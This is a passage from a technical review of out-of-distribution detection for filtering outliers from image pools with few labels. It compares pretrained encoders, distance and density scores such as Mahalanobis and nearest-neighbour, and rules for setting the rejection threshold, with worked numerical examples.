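Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared six pretrained encoders of the same size without tuning them, using ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known ones. Across four outlier sets of species, scenes and textures, DINOv2 with a nearest-neighbour distance had an average FPR95 of 29.27%, compared with 54.23% for SigLIP, a relative of CLIP.

They also used OpenImages, a large labelled photo collection, to test fine distinctions. They randomly picked 1,000 classes as known and another 1,000 as ordinary outliers. For a harder set of outliers, they chose classes that share a parent category with the known classes in WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning. The table gives the FPR95 for both outlier sets.

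| Encoder and score | Random classes (%) | Related classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised ImageNet, nearest neighbour | 15.01 | 33.24 |
| CLIP, learned negative prompts | 9.87 | 29.87 |
| CLIP, confidence | 43.23 | 62.21 |
| DINOv2, nearest neighbour | 8.16 | 17.23 |
| DINOv2, confidence | 31.38 | 54.32 |

On related classes, the best DINOv2 result is 17.23% and the best CLIP result is 29.87%, but they use different scores as well as different encoders. The CLIP result comes from a method that learns text prompts describing what each class is not, and the study has no nearest-neighbour result for CLIP on these data. When both encoders use confidence as the score, the gap shrinks from about 13 points to 8. The AUROCs of the two best entries are also close, at 96.38% and 95.76%. For DINOv2, replacing confidence with a distance made far more difference than changing the encoder. The nearest-neighbour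 results give the cleanest comparison between encoders, and there DINOv2 made about half as many errors as the supervised ImageNet network.

Newer encoders do better, and the choice of score matters less with them. Barkley, Culbertson and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested frozen DINOv3 encoders in three sizes in *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning*. They used two scores: the Mahalanobis distance to the mean of all the inliers, ignoring classes, and a score from a small diffusion model trained on the same features. In the CIFAR tests, they shrank every image to 32 pixels before enlarging it, so that outliers could not be detected by their sharpness.

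With the Mahalanobis distance, the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100 rose from 86.4% with the small encoder to 92.3% with the medium one and 97.0% with the large one. Eleven earlier generative detectors scored between 47.7% and 83.0% on the same pair. On two harder outlier sets, with 200 known classes from ImageNet, the average rose from 70.7% to 88.7%. The gap between the two scores on these sets fell from 9.3 points with the small encoder to 0.5 with the large one. Against house numbers, however, the Mahalanobis AUROC fell from 99.7% to 98.3% as the encoder grew.

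These results make one figure from the earlier comparison look optimistic. Zhao, Liu and colleagues report an FPR95 of 8.9% for DINOv2 on two outlier sets chosen for their difficulty. On one of them, NINCO, the medium DINOv3 encoder, which is about the same size, reached an AUROC of only 80.0%. The known classes and the scores differ, so the results do not strictly contradict each other.

The pattern also holds for text. On CLINC150, where the outliers are requests that fit none of the known intents, the Mahalanobis distance rose from 79.1% with the language model BERT (2018) to 90.3% with Qwen3-4B (2025). However, Barkley and colleagues fitted their scores to data containing only inliers. Someone cleaning a contaminated pool has to fit them to either the few labelled examples or a pool that already contains the outliers.

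### Class or image source

With photographs, as with the MRI scans, a high AUROC may reflect only where the images came from. The usual CIFAR-10 benchmark treats all of Tiny-ImageNet as outliers, but Yang and colleagues found that 1,207 of its 10,000 test images show CIFAR-10 classes, including several breeds of dog. After they moved those images to the inlier side, the FPR95 of ODIN, a detector based on softmax confidence, rose from 0.46% to 55.0%, and that of an energy-based detector rose from 1.56% to 50.6%.

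There are now 11,207 inliers, so a detector that accepts 95% of them can reject at most 560. Rejecting everything from Tiny-ImageNet would reject 1,207 inliers, so the threshold has to loosen until at least 647 of those are accepted, which is 54%. If the detector cannot tell a Tiny-ImageNet dog from a Tiny-ImageNet teapot, it will also accept about 54% of the true outliers, which is close to what Yang and colleagues measured. This suggests that the detectors had mostly learned to recognise the dataset.

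This cannot be the whole explanation, because ODIN's AUROC fell from 99.8% to 88.8%, and a detector that only failed to distinguish classes would still have scored about 94%. The two benchmarks probably differ in some other way, perhaps in how their images were resized.

Most scores do depend on class. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) sorted subsets of a larger ImageNet by how much their classes and style differ from the known data. For most detectors, AUROC rose by nearly 40% from the smallest change of class to the largest, but changes of style affected them too. *ImageNet-OOD* found that detectors flagged unusual renditions of known classes more readily than photographs of new classes, even when the two sets were about equally far from ImageNet in appearance.

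Most of these experiments used classifiers trained on the known classes, and a pretrained encoder may behave better or worse. For a pool filter, the effect depends on how the pool was collected. If the outliers come from one website and the inliers from another, a filter that detects the source will look excellent. If everything comes from a single crawl, the same filter has no difference in source to detect. If the whole pool comes from a different source than the labelled images, the filter may throw away the in-class images along with the outliers. Labelling a few dozen pool images by hand takes little time and shows whether in-class images from the pool get scores similar to those of the labelled set.

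### When training squeezes the classes

Long training on class labels leads to neural collapse, a change in the geometry of the features that can hide outliers. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (2026) describes how the variation within each class vanishes, the class means spread out evenly, and the last layer's weights line up with those means. The means of $C$ classes then span only $C-1$ dimensions. With six animal classes, the features lie almost entirely in the same five directions that the last layer uses, so a distance over all 512 features provides little information beyond what confidence does.

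Shrinking a direction doesn't change the Mahalanobis distance if the trucks and the animals shrink by the same factor, because the trucks' distance relative to the animals' spread stays the same. But implementations add a small constant to the variances for numerical stability, and this constant matters when the variance is small. Suppose trucks lie 0.1 away from the animals along a "wheels" direction, the animals' variance there is 0.001 and the constant is 0.00001. The direction adds about 9.9 to the squared distance. If training shrinks the direction a hundredfold, the offset becomes 0.001 and the variance 0.0000001, so the direction adds only about 0.1 and barely separates the trucks from the animals. *Breaking Semantic Hegemony* (2026) argues more generally that the compression which helps classification also makes networks miss some simple kinds of outlier.

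*Don't Collapse Your Features* (Ray, 2026) tested CenterLoss, an extra loss term that pulls each feature vector towards the centre of its class, by training a ResNet-18 on 45,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images with and without it. The outliers were images of house numbers, 50 classes from CIFAR-100, and random noise. The average AUROC was lower with CenterLoss (93.66%) than without it (94.83%), while classification accuracy was slightly higher (93.40% against 93.11%).

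This is weak evidence because the comparison uses a single random seed. Ray repeated the CenterLoss version with five seeds and got an average of 93.37%, a standard deviation of 0.85 points and a best result of 94.48%. He never reran the version without CenterLoss, so the difference of 1.17 points could easily be chance. The score also depends on a small network that Ray trained with house numbers and noise as example outliers, not only on distance. His explanation for the difference, that tight clusters leave less room between classes and distort the covariance estimate, remains a hypothesis.

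Fine-tuning is another way to test for the effect. When Zhao, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned DINOv2 on ImageNet's labels, its accuracy rose from 81.70% to 85.96%. Detection got worse on three of the four outlier sets, but it improved enough on the fourth that the average FPR95 fell only slightly, from 29.27% to 28.34%. The theory of collapse might suggest more harm to detection than this.

The supervised encoders in Miyai and colleagues' experiments seem to contradict this, since packing each ImageNet class into a tighter cluster made outliers easier to detect. The difference probably lies in which classes the labels cover. ImageNet's 1,000 labels included the outliers' classes, so those classes got their own clusters. With only six animal labels, trucks get no cluster, and training does not push the encoder to keep them separate from horses. This is a second reason, besides confirmation bias,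 to compute a filter's distances with a frozen encoder.

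## Distance and density scores

A frozen encoder gives every image a feature vector, but we still need to turn that vector into one number for how strange the image is. Suppose five labelled images of one class have the feature vectors (−2,0), (−1,0), (0,0), (1,0) and (2,0), and the unlabelled pool contains A = (3,0) and B = (0,2). The Euclidean distance from the labelled mean, (0,0), is 3 for A and 2 for B, so A seems stranger. But the distance to the nearest labelled image is 1 for A and 2 for B, so by that measure B seems stranger.

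A lies just beyond the end of the line along which the class varies, while B lies in a direction in which none of the labelled images vary. Much of the difference between scores is in how much weight they give to each kind of departure. For every score below except cosine similarity, a higher value means a more unusual image.

### Cosine similarity to a prototype

Park and colleagues use the angle between an image's features and the class prototypes. Their score for an unlabelled image $u$ is

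$$s(u) = \max_c \frac{g(\Phi(u))\cdot v_c}{\lVert g(\Phi(u))\rVert\,\lVert v_c\rVert}, \qquad v_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} g(\Phi(x_i))$$

where $\Phi$ is the encoder, $g$ is the small network that SimCLR trains on top of it, and $N_c$ is the number of labelled images of class $c$. The score needs only the labelled images' outputs. Computing it takes one dot product per class, which is negligible next to running the encoder.

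A cosine similarity score can work with very few labels. With four labelled images for each of CIFAR-10's six animal classes and the other four classes as outliers, the AUROC was 98.1% at a contamination rate of 40%, 98.5% at 50% and 98.9% at 67%. The encoder had trained on the unlabelled pool, so it had already learned to tell the vehicle pictures apart. Park and colleagues did not try other distances on the same features, so it is unclear how much of the result is due to cosine similarity.

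Because only the angle counts, the score depends on where the origin is. The prototype in the example is at (0,0), so it has no direction. If all seven points are moved five units to the right, the prototype becomes (5,0), A becomes (8,0) and B becomes (5,2). A then has a similarity of 1, the highest possible, and B has 0.93.

A prototype can also be a poor summary of a class. If half the labelled dogs have features pointing along (1,0) and the other half along (0,1), their average points along (1,1). Every dog then has a similarity of 0.71 to the prototype, while an outlier with features pointing along (1,1) has a similarity of 1.

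### Mahalanobis distance with a shared covariance

Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed this score in 2018, and Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, set out its definition:

$$M(z) = \min_c\,(z-\mu_c)^\top\hat\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c), \qquad \hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top$$

Here $z$ is the image's feature vector, $\mu_c$ is the prototype of class $c$, and $n$ is the number of labelled images. The score models each class as a Gaussian centred on its prototype, with the same covariance $\hat\Sigma$ for every class. Apart from constants, $M$ is minus twice the log density of the closest Gaussian at $z$.

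The squared Mahalanobis distance can be written as a sum over the principal directions of the covariance, $\sum_i y_i^2/\lambda_i$, where $\lambda_i$ is the variance of the features along direction $i$ and $y_i$ is the image's offset from the prototype in that direction. A small offset in a direction where the class hardly varies can therefore add more to the distance than a large offset in a direction where it varies a lot.

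Kamoi and Kobayashi tested which feature directions matter for classification and for outlier detection, using a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 with house numbers as the outliers. They split its 512 directions into the nine with the largest variance and the remaining 503. A classifier using only the nine reached 94.1% accuracy, the same as with all 512, whereas one using only the other 503 reached 20.5%. The 503 low-variance directions were better at detecting outliers, with an AUROC of 94.05%, against 88.09% for the nine and 93.92% for all 512. The Euclidean distance from the mean, which the nine directions dominate, reached 89.33%.

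So the directions that don't help with classification were the most useful for detection. This also means the score depends on the smallest variances in the covariance matrix, which are the hardest to estimate.

### Estimating a covariance from few labels

In the worked example the covariance is diag(2, 0), because the five images have variance 2 in the first feature and none in the second. The zero means this matrix has no inverse, so the Mahalanobis distance is undefined. Adding 0.25 to both diagonal entries gives diag(2.25, 0.25). The squared distance is then 9/2.25 = 4 for A and 4/0.25 = 16 for B, so B is the more unusual image, as it is under the nearest-neighbour distance.

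The choice of 0.25 was arbitrary, but it affects which image looks stranger. With a constant of 1.6, both images get a squared distance of 2.5. With any larger constant, A gets the larger distance, as it did under Euclidean distance. The pseudo-inverse is another possible fix. It ignores every direction of zero variance, so A gets a squared distance of 4.5 and B gets 0, which makes B look perfectly typical. The labelled images don't show which answer is right, because the class may never vary in the second feature, or these five images may just happen not to.

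Four labelled images in each of six classes make 24 images, and subtracting the six class means leaves at most 18 independent deviations. With 512 features, the estimated variance is therefore exactly zero in at least 494 directions, and how much those directions count depends entirely on the constant added to the variance. A new image of a deer, one of the six classes, will almost certainly differ from the 24 labelled images in some of these directions. If the constant is small, the deer will look like an outlier.

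Tens of labels are far too few to estimate a 512 × 512 covariance, which has 131,328 separate entries, and adding more helps slowly. If the true variance is 1 in every direction and the features are roughly Gaussian, the Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result about random matrices, gives the range of the estimated variances. With 100 labels per class, they run from about 0.005 to 3.7, so some direction gets about 200 times the weight it should. With 400 labels per class, they run from about 0.29 to 2.1.

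One remedy is shrinkage, which blends the estimate with a plain multiple of the identity matrix:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,\frac{\operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{d}\,I$$

Here $d$ is the number of features and $\lambda$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\lambda = 1$ the ranking is the same as with Euclidean distance. In the example, $\lambda = 0.25$ gives diag(1.75, 0.25) and squared distances of about 5.1 for A and 16 for B. Shrinkage prevents extreme weights, but it adds no information about how the class varies in directions that the labelled images do not cover. $\lambda$ is also hard to tune without known outliers.

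The practical reason for sharing one covariance across classes is that pooling provides more information for estimating it. Even with 400 labelled images per class, a separate covariance for each class would rest on at most 399 independent deviations and would have no inverse in 512 dimensions. Six classes together provide 2,394. Pooling assumes, however, that the features of a frog vary in the same way as those of a horse. Kamoi and Kobayashi think this is implausible, since a trained classifier tends to spread each class along its own ray from the origin.

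Another option is to estimate the covariance from a larger sample without labels. Kamoi and Kobayashi fitted a single Gaussian to all the CIFAR-10 features, ignoring the classes, and got an AUROC of 93.92%, the same as with the class-based score. When they tuned the detector on one set of outliers and tested it on another, the class-free score was worse than the class-based one with CIFAR-10 as the known data and Tiny-ImageNet as the outliers (92.9% against 96.5%), but slightly better with CIFAR-100 as the known data (74.1% against 71.9%). The class-free Mahalanobis scores that Barkley and colleagues computed with DINOv3 also suggest that labels are not essential for estimating the covariance.

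*Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection* uses extra data in this way, adding 142 unlabelled X-rays from the hospital where the classifier will work to its 20 or 40 labelled ones. The total is at most 182 images, but the network has 1,024 features, so the covariance matrix has no ordinary inverse and the score must depend partly on how the software handles this.

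The borrowed sample must not contain outliers. Suppose we estimate the covariance from the contaminated pool itself, in which 70% of the images vary like the labelled ones and 30% lie at B. The outliers raise the variance of the second feature to 0.84, and the variance of the first falls to 1.4. After adding 0.25 to each, the squared distance from the labelled mean is about 5.5 for A and 3.7 for B, so B looks closer than A because the outliers have inflated the variance in their own direction. A sample from a source known to contain only the right classes avoids this, if one exists.

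### Subtracting a background distance

Some variation is common to every class, such as lighting or image quality, and it may mask the small differences that distinguish a near outlier. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which Jie Ren and colleagues proposed in 2021, tries to remove it by subtracting a background distance. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, write it as

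$$\text{RMD}(z) = \min_c\big[(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c)\big] - (z-\mu_0)^\top\Sigma_0^{-1}(z-\mu_0)$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\Sigma_0$ are the mean and covariance of all the labelled data with the classes ignored. It needs a second covariance matrix and costs about twice as much to compute. It inherits the estimation problem in both matrices.

When there are few classes, the subtraction removes most directions from the score. The overall covariance $\Sigma_0$ equals the within-class covariance $\Sigma$ plus the spread of the class means. Once the features are rescaled so that $\Sigma$ is the identity, the two distances cancel in any direction where the class means coincide. The means of six animal classes differ in at most five directions, so at most five of the 512 affect the score.

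An example with two classes demonstrates this. One class has labelled images at (3,0), (4,0), (5,0), (6,0) and (7,0), and the other has them at the mirror-image points from (−3,0) to (−7,0). Adding 0.25 to each variance gives a within-class covariance of diag(2.25, 0.25) and an overall covariance of diag(27.25, 0.25). An outlier at (5,2) has a squared distance of 16 from its nearest class and about 16.92 from the background, so its relative distance is −0.92. An image exactly at the class centre (5,0) also gets −0.92, so the score cannot detect the outlier.

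On a six-class problem, relative Mahalanobis distance discards the low-variance directions that contributed most to detection in Kamoi and Kobayashi's experiment, so it is probably a poor choice for a pool with so few classes. This weakness is hard to see on ImageNet benchmarks because, with 1,000 classes, the score can keep up to 999 directions, which is nearly all the features of many networks.

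### Distance to the k-th nearest neighbour

Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, dropped the Gaussian assumption. They divide every feature vector by its length and measure the distance from the new image to its $k$-th closest labelled image:

$$r_k(z) = \lVert \bar z - \bar z_{(k)} \rVert, \qquad \bar z = z/\lVert z\rVert$$

The distance from an image to its $k$-th nearest labelled image also estimates density. If this distance is large, labelled images are sparse around the image. The score requires the stored features of all the labelled images but no matrix inverse, and it still works when a class forms two separate clusters.

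Dividing each feature vector by its length is essential. In Sun and colleagues' ImageNet experiment, this lowered FPR95 from about 99% to about 38%, so the score was close to useless without it. The in-class images had longer feature vectors than the outliers, so their vectors could be far apart even when they pointed in similar directions. Sun and colleagues also got better results from the encoder's features than from the outputs of the small network on top, which Park and colleagues use. Sun and colleagues suggest that the small network discards information.

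Scoring was also fast. With more than a million reference images, it took 10.31 milliseconds per image, including the run of the network, compared with 35.83 for Mahalanobis distance and 7.04 for confidence. With a random 1% of the reference images, about ten per class, the time fell to 7.04 milliseconds and the FPR95 hardly changed, at 54.32% compared with 54.68%. Ten images per class may therefore be enough as reference points for a good representation, but the network itself had trained on all the labels, so this does not show that ten labels per class are enough to build a detector.

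The choice of $k$ depends on the size of the reference set. Sun and colleagues used 50 for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet, or 10 with the 1% subset. With four labelled images per class, the nearest neighbours must include an image from another class if $k$ is above 4, while at $k = 1$ the score depends on a single image, which may be mislabelled or unusual.

### Nearest neighbours in many dimensions

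In a space with many dimensions, random points tend to lie at nearly the same distance from one another, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly closer than the rest. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates this with 50,000 points spread uniformly in a cube with 2,048 dimensions and sides of length 1. A smaller cube that contains ten of the points on average needs sides of length 0.9958, almost the full width of the original, because $0.9958^{2048} \approx 10/50{,}000$.

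They also prove a bound. Suppose $N$ labelled images have $m$ features. The nearest-neighbour estimate of the gap in density between inliers and outliers can fall short of the true gap by a term of order

$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^{1/m} + \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}}$$

With $k = 50$ and $N = 50{,}000$, the first part is about 0.25 for five features and 0.99 for 512. Adding labelled images hardly reduces it when $m$ is large. Using fewer features reduces it, but may also remove the information that distinguishes the outliers.

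Both arguments probably overstate the problem for a trained encoder, because its features do not fill the space evenly. In the ResNet that Kamoi and Kobayashi examined, nine of the 512 directions accounted for about 70% of the variance. The bound also describes the worst case, and its hidden constants could be large or small.

To address this, Ghosal and colleagues train the classifier so that each class relies on few features. An ordinary classifier scores a class by multiplying each feature's value by its weight and adding up all the products. Theirs adds up only the $s$ largest. If the products for "dog" are 6, 1 and −1 and $s = 2$, the class score is 6 + 1 = 7. At test time they compute the usual nearest-neighbour distance on this network's features.

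A DenseNet trained in this way on CIFAR-100 had an average FPR95 of 31.25%, compared with 47.21% for nearest neighbours on an ordinarily trained network and 56.93% for Mahalanobis distance. But the method needs a fully labelled training set, and it changes the encoder, so it does not suit someone who wants to keep a pretrained encoder frozen.

An alternative that needs less computation is to project the frozen features onto their main principal directions before computing a score. In *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) found that one such projection for the whole dataset improved detection broadly on convolutional networks, while a separate projection for each predicted class worked better on fine-tuned vision transformers. Projection is risky given Kamoi and Kobayashi's result, because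 it may remove the low-variance directions that reveal the outliers.

### A product of histograms

The Covid-19 study, *Dealing with Distribution Mismatch in Semi-supervised Deep Learning for Covid-19 Detection*, avoids both the covariance and the Gaussian assumption by treating each feature separately. It builds a normalised histogram $p_r$ of the values that feature $r$ takes in the reference images, and scores an unlabelled image by

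$$\mathcal{H}(u) = -\sum_{r=1}^{d}\ln p_r(z_r)$$

The score adds the log probabilities of all the features, which treats the features as independent. Computing it requires the reference features and a choice of bins. Building the histograms took much longer than computing one covariance matrix.

The histogram score assumes that features are independent, which is false when they are correlated. Suppose the labelled images lie at (−2,−2), (−1,−1), (0,0), (1,1) and (2,2), and the pool contains an image at (2,−2). Each of its two values is common on its own, so it gets the same histogram score as the labelled image at (2,2), even though no labelled image combines those values. Mahalanobis distance accounts for the correlation. With 0.25 added to the variances, the squared distance is 32 for (2,−2) and 1.9 for (2,2). Correlated features also cause double counting in the histogram score. If ten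 features all measure brightness, the score penalises an unusually dark image ten times.

With few reference images, many histogram bins are empty, and an image that falls into an empty bin has probability zero and an infinite score unless the software sets a minimum probability. Even ordinary images often fall into empty bins. For any continuous feature, a new value has a $2/(n+1)$ chance of lying outside the range of $n$ earlier values from the same distribution. With 20 labelled images that chance is 9.5%, so an ordinary new image falls outside the range on about 49 of 512 features. Adding the 142 borrowed X-rays reduces the number to about six. Borrowed data therefore help histograms at least as much as they help the covariance.

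### The length of the feature vector

Sun and colleagues normalised the features for their own score but not for the Mahalanobis distance they compared it with. Müller and Hein (2025) show in *Mahalanobis++* how much difference normalisation makes. Gaussian features with around 1,000 dimensions should have nearly the same length within a class, but in several strong ImageNet classifiers the lengths varied far more, both within and between classes.

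In a SwinV2 transformer, images with short feature vectors had small Mahalanobis distances whether they were inliers or outliers, so the detector accepted the outliers too. Plain images, such as a single block of colour, tend to produce weak activations and therefore short vectors. With SwinV2, Mahalanobis distance failed on 10 of 17 simple synthetic sets of this kind, where failure means an FPR95 of at least 10%.

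Dividing every feature vector by its length before estimating the means and the covariance removed all 10 failures. It also made the class distributions more similar in shape, which using a shared covariance assumes. A measure of how much the class variances differ from the shared variance fell from 0.26 to 0.12. In a vision transformer whose feature lengths were already well behaved, the same measure stayed at 0.05 and dividing by length made detection slightly worse.

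Janiak and colleagues generalise the idea by replacing $z$ with $z/\lVert z\rVert^{\beta}$. Setting $\beta = 0$ leaves the features unchanged, $\beta = 1$ gives them all length 1, and $\beta = 0.5$ shortens a vector of length 4 to length 2. The researchers found that the best $\beta$ differed widely between models and between sets of outliers, and devised a rule for choosing it from inliers alone. The rule uses the 50 nearest neighbours of each image and the detailed shape of the within-class covariance, so it is of little use with tens of labels.

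Both studies used ImageNet's 1,000 classes as the known classes and measured average FPR95 on the same five outlier sets. Müller and Hein also tested eight networks with CIFAR-100's classes as the known ones.

| Average FPR95 (%) | Müller and Hein, 44 ImageNet models | Janiak and colleagues, 12 ImageNet models | Müller and Hein, 8 CIFAR-100 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 52.7 | 52.7 | 62.1 |
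| Nearest neighbour | 48.9 | 40.1 | 50.9 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 37.2 | 52.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 34.9 | 36.0 | 44.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 37.2 | – |
| Relative Mahalanobis, normalised | 38.9 | 36.1 | – |

Normalised Mahalanobis distance was the best of these scores in all three comparisons, but by varying amounts. It beat the ordinary version by 7.6 points in the larger study and by only 1.2 in the smaller one, and choosing $\beta$ automatically gained another 0.7. The choice of models probably explains much of the difference. All 12 models in the smaller study are transformers, whereas the 44 in the larger one include many convolutional networks, which gained more. One of these, a ResNet-50 trained with a contrastive loss that uses labels, went from 95.5% to 44.5% and alone accounts for more than a point of the average gain.

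The choice of network mattered more than the choice of score. On CIFAR-100, the best result for a small vision transformer pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet was 18.6%, while no score did better than 67.7% for the three ResNet-type networks.

### Near and far outliers

Averages hide the difference between near and far outliers, so the next table gives Müller and Hein's results for one model, the SwinV2 transformer, on three of the five outlier sets. SSB-hard contains classes chosen for their similarity to ImageNet's, NINCO's makers removed images that contained ImageNet classes, and iNaturalist has photographs of species. The energy score combines the classifier's raw class scores and uses no distances.

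| FPR95 (%) | SSB-hard | NINCO | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 47.8 | 38.3 | 13.9 |
| Nearest neighbour | 82.3 | 57.2 | 6.8 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.4 | 58.2 | 3.5 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 74.0 | 48.2 | 3.5 |
| Mahalanobis, normalised | 62.0 | 31.3 | 1.6 |

All the distance scores detected iNaturalist outliers well and SSB-hard outliers badly. On SSB-hard, the energy score beat all of them, including the normalised Mahalanobis distance. Relative Mahalanobis distance improved detection on the two harder sets, as intended, but normalising the ordinary Mahalanobis distance helped more. Both changes still left most of the SSB-hard outliers undetected.

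Smaller networks show a similar pattern. Ghosal and colleagues trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 and measured FPR95 on far and near outliers. It was 18.50% on far outliers and 58.34% on near ones for nearest neighbours, 14.99% and 50.10% for their own method, 28.40% and 50.64% for the energy score, and 44.55% and 87.71% for Mahalanobis distance. Nearest neighbours clearly beat the energy score on far outliers but lost to it on near ones.

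Neither Mahalanobis distance nor nearest neighbours is consistently better, even on far outliers. On Sun and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, Mahalanobis distance did better on house numbers, with an FPR95 of 9.24% against 27.97%, but worse on photographs of places, with 83.50% against 47.84%. When they fine-tuned a vision transformer on ImageNet, nearest neighbours did better on all four of their outlier sets. Müller and Hein found Mahalanobis distance far ahead on a transformer of the same size, at 25.7% against 54.3%, but they used different outlier sets, and their transformer may have been trained differently.

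Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier looked for a pattern in these reversals. They trained convolutional networks and vision transformers on four small image collections under several training methods, and used CLIP's features to sort the outlier sets into near, middle and far. On convolutional networks, scores based on the classifier's margins did best on near outliers, and scores based on feature geometry became more competitive for more distant outliers. On fine-tuned transformers, the best scores were mostly those that measure how badly a low-dimensional approximation reproduces the features.

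They also trained a predictor that takes eight measurements of how far a network's features have collapsed around the class means and returns a shortlist of suitable scores. Compared with the best single fixed score, the shortlist cut the gap to the ideal choice by 55–80%. This somewhat overstates the predictor's performance, because the calculation uses the best score on the list, and a longer list is more likely to include a good one. Someone without known outliers would still have to choose one score from the list.

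Nearly all these comparisons used a large labelled set, often more than a million images. With tens of labels, cosine similarity to prototypes and normalised nearest-neighbour distance are safer, since neither needs a good classifier or a matrix inverse. Mahalanobis distance becomes reasonable with a few thousand clean images from the right source, which can be unlabelled, to estimate the covariance. The X-ray study compared Mahalanobis distance with histograms at 20 and 40 labels, but it measured the accuracy of the classifier trained on the filtered pool, not how well each score separated the images.

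## Choosing the threshold, and what can be guaranteed

A score ranks the examples in the pool, but filtering them also requires a threshold. In the earlier example with twenty animals and five vehicles, a distance threshold of 20 accepts every animal but also two vehicles, while a threshold of 12 rejects every vehicle but also eight animals. In a real pool, we don't know which images are vehicles, so we can't count these errors to choose the best threshold.

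### Rules for placing the cut

A common rule is to set the threshold so that it accepts 95% of the labelled images. The images used to set the threshold need to be separate from those used to define the distances, because the nearest labelled neighbour of a labelled image is the image itself, at distance zero. Suppose we hold back 20 labelled images and set the threshold at the largest of their distances. A new in-class image is equally likely to take any of the 21 places in the ranking, so it falls beyond the threshold with probability 1/21, or 4.8%. This holds for any score, provided that the new image comes from the same distribution as the 20.

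That 4.8% is an average over all possible sets of 20 held-back images. For about one set in twenty, the cut will accept fewer than 86% of the in-class images. With 1,000 held-back images and a cut at the 50th largest distance, the accepted share will usually lie between 93.6% and 96.4%, but a project with only 24 labels cannot hold back even 20 of them.

Park and colleagues use the mean and standard deviation of the labelled images' scores instead. Their score is the cosine similarity to the nearest prototype, so ordinary images score high, and they reject everything below

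$$t = \mu_l - 2\sigma_l$$

This rule would accept about 98% of new in-class images if their scores followed the same Gaussian distribution as those of the labelled images. With four labels for each of the six animal classes and an unlabelled pool that was 40% vehicles, it accepted 63.61% of the animals and rejected 99.76% of the vehicles.

Much of the shortfall probably comes from scoring the labelled images against prototypes that they helped to form. Suppose that all the feature vectors have the same length and any two pictures of the same class have a cosine similarity of 0.5. With $n$ labelled images in the class, the similarities to the prototype are

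$$\text{labelled image: } \sqrt{\frac{1+0.5(n-1)}{n}}, \qquad \text{new image: } \frac{0.5}{\sqrt{\big(1+0.5(n-1)\big)/n}}$$

With 400 labels, both are about 0.71. With 25 they are 0.72 and 0.69, and with four they are 0.79 and 0.63, so the threshold is too strict for new images.

With one label per class, the rule rejects every unlabelled image except any whose features point in exactly the same direction as a labelled image's. Each labelled image is its own prototype, so its similarity is exactly 1. The labelled scores therefore have mean 1 and standard deviation 0, which puts the threshold at 1, and the rejected images all score below that. Moving the cut to three or four standard deviations doesn't help, because the standard deviation is still 0. Scoring each labelled image against a prototype built from the others in its class removes the bias (in the example with four labels it gives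 0.61, close to the 0.63 of a new image), but it needs at least two labels per class.

Otsu's method ignores the labels and looks for two groups among the pool's scores. It tries every cut and keeps the one that maximises

$$w_0\,w_1\,(m_0-m_1)^2$$

where $w_0$ and $w_1$ are the shares of the pool on either side and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the two average scores. This works well when both groups are large. Suppose the in-class distances are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and all the outliers sit at 15. If 40% of the pool are outliers, a cut between the groups gives 24 and a cut at 5 gives about 18, so the method finds the gap. If only 4% are outliers, the cut between the groups gives 3.8 and the cut at 5 gives 7.8. The best cut is then near 5.6, and the filter throws away about 44% of the in-class images despite the obvious gap. On a clean pool it would throw away half. Yu and colleagues blamed a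 misplaced cut of this kind for the accuracy that their filter lost on a nearly clean pool.

Someone who knows the contamination rate can remove that share of the pool, starting with the most unusual images. In the example with animals and vehicles, removing the five largest of the 25 distances takes out three vehicles and two animals, and leaves two vehicles in. This rule always removes as many in-class images as it leaves outliers, because each outlier that stays in takes the place of an in-class image. The rate is usually unknown, but labelling a random 200 images from the pool would estimate a rate of 30% to within about six points. A wrong rate makes some errors unavoidable. Removing 30% of a 50,000-image pool that holds only 20% outliers discards at least 5,000 in-class images.

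### The contamination rate and the purity of the accepted images

Take a filter that accepts 95% of in-class images and 20% of outliers, and apply it to two pools of 50,000 images.

| | Pool with 80% outliers | Pool with 20% outliers |
|---|---|---|
| In-class images accepted | 9,500 of 10,000 | 38,000 of 40,000 |
| Outliers accepted | 8,000 of 40,000 | 2,000 of 10,000 |
| Share of accepted images that are in-class | 54% | 95% |

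The arithmetic is easiest in odds. If the filter accepts a share $a$ of the in-class images and a share $b$ of the outliers, then

$$\frac{\text{in-class accepted}}{\text{outliers accepted}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi}\cdot\frac{a}{b}$$

This filter multiplies the ratio of in-class images to outliers by 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 in any pool. A ratio of 1 to 4 becomes about 1.2 to 1, and a ratio of 4 to 1 becomes 19 to 1. To reach 95% purity in the pool with 80% outliers, a filter that accepts 95% of the in-class images could accept at most 1.25% of the outliers. DINOv2's nearest-neighbour score, which had an FPR95 of 8.16% on randomly chosen OpenImages classes, would reach 74% purity in that pool.

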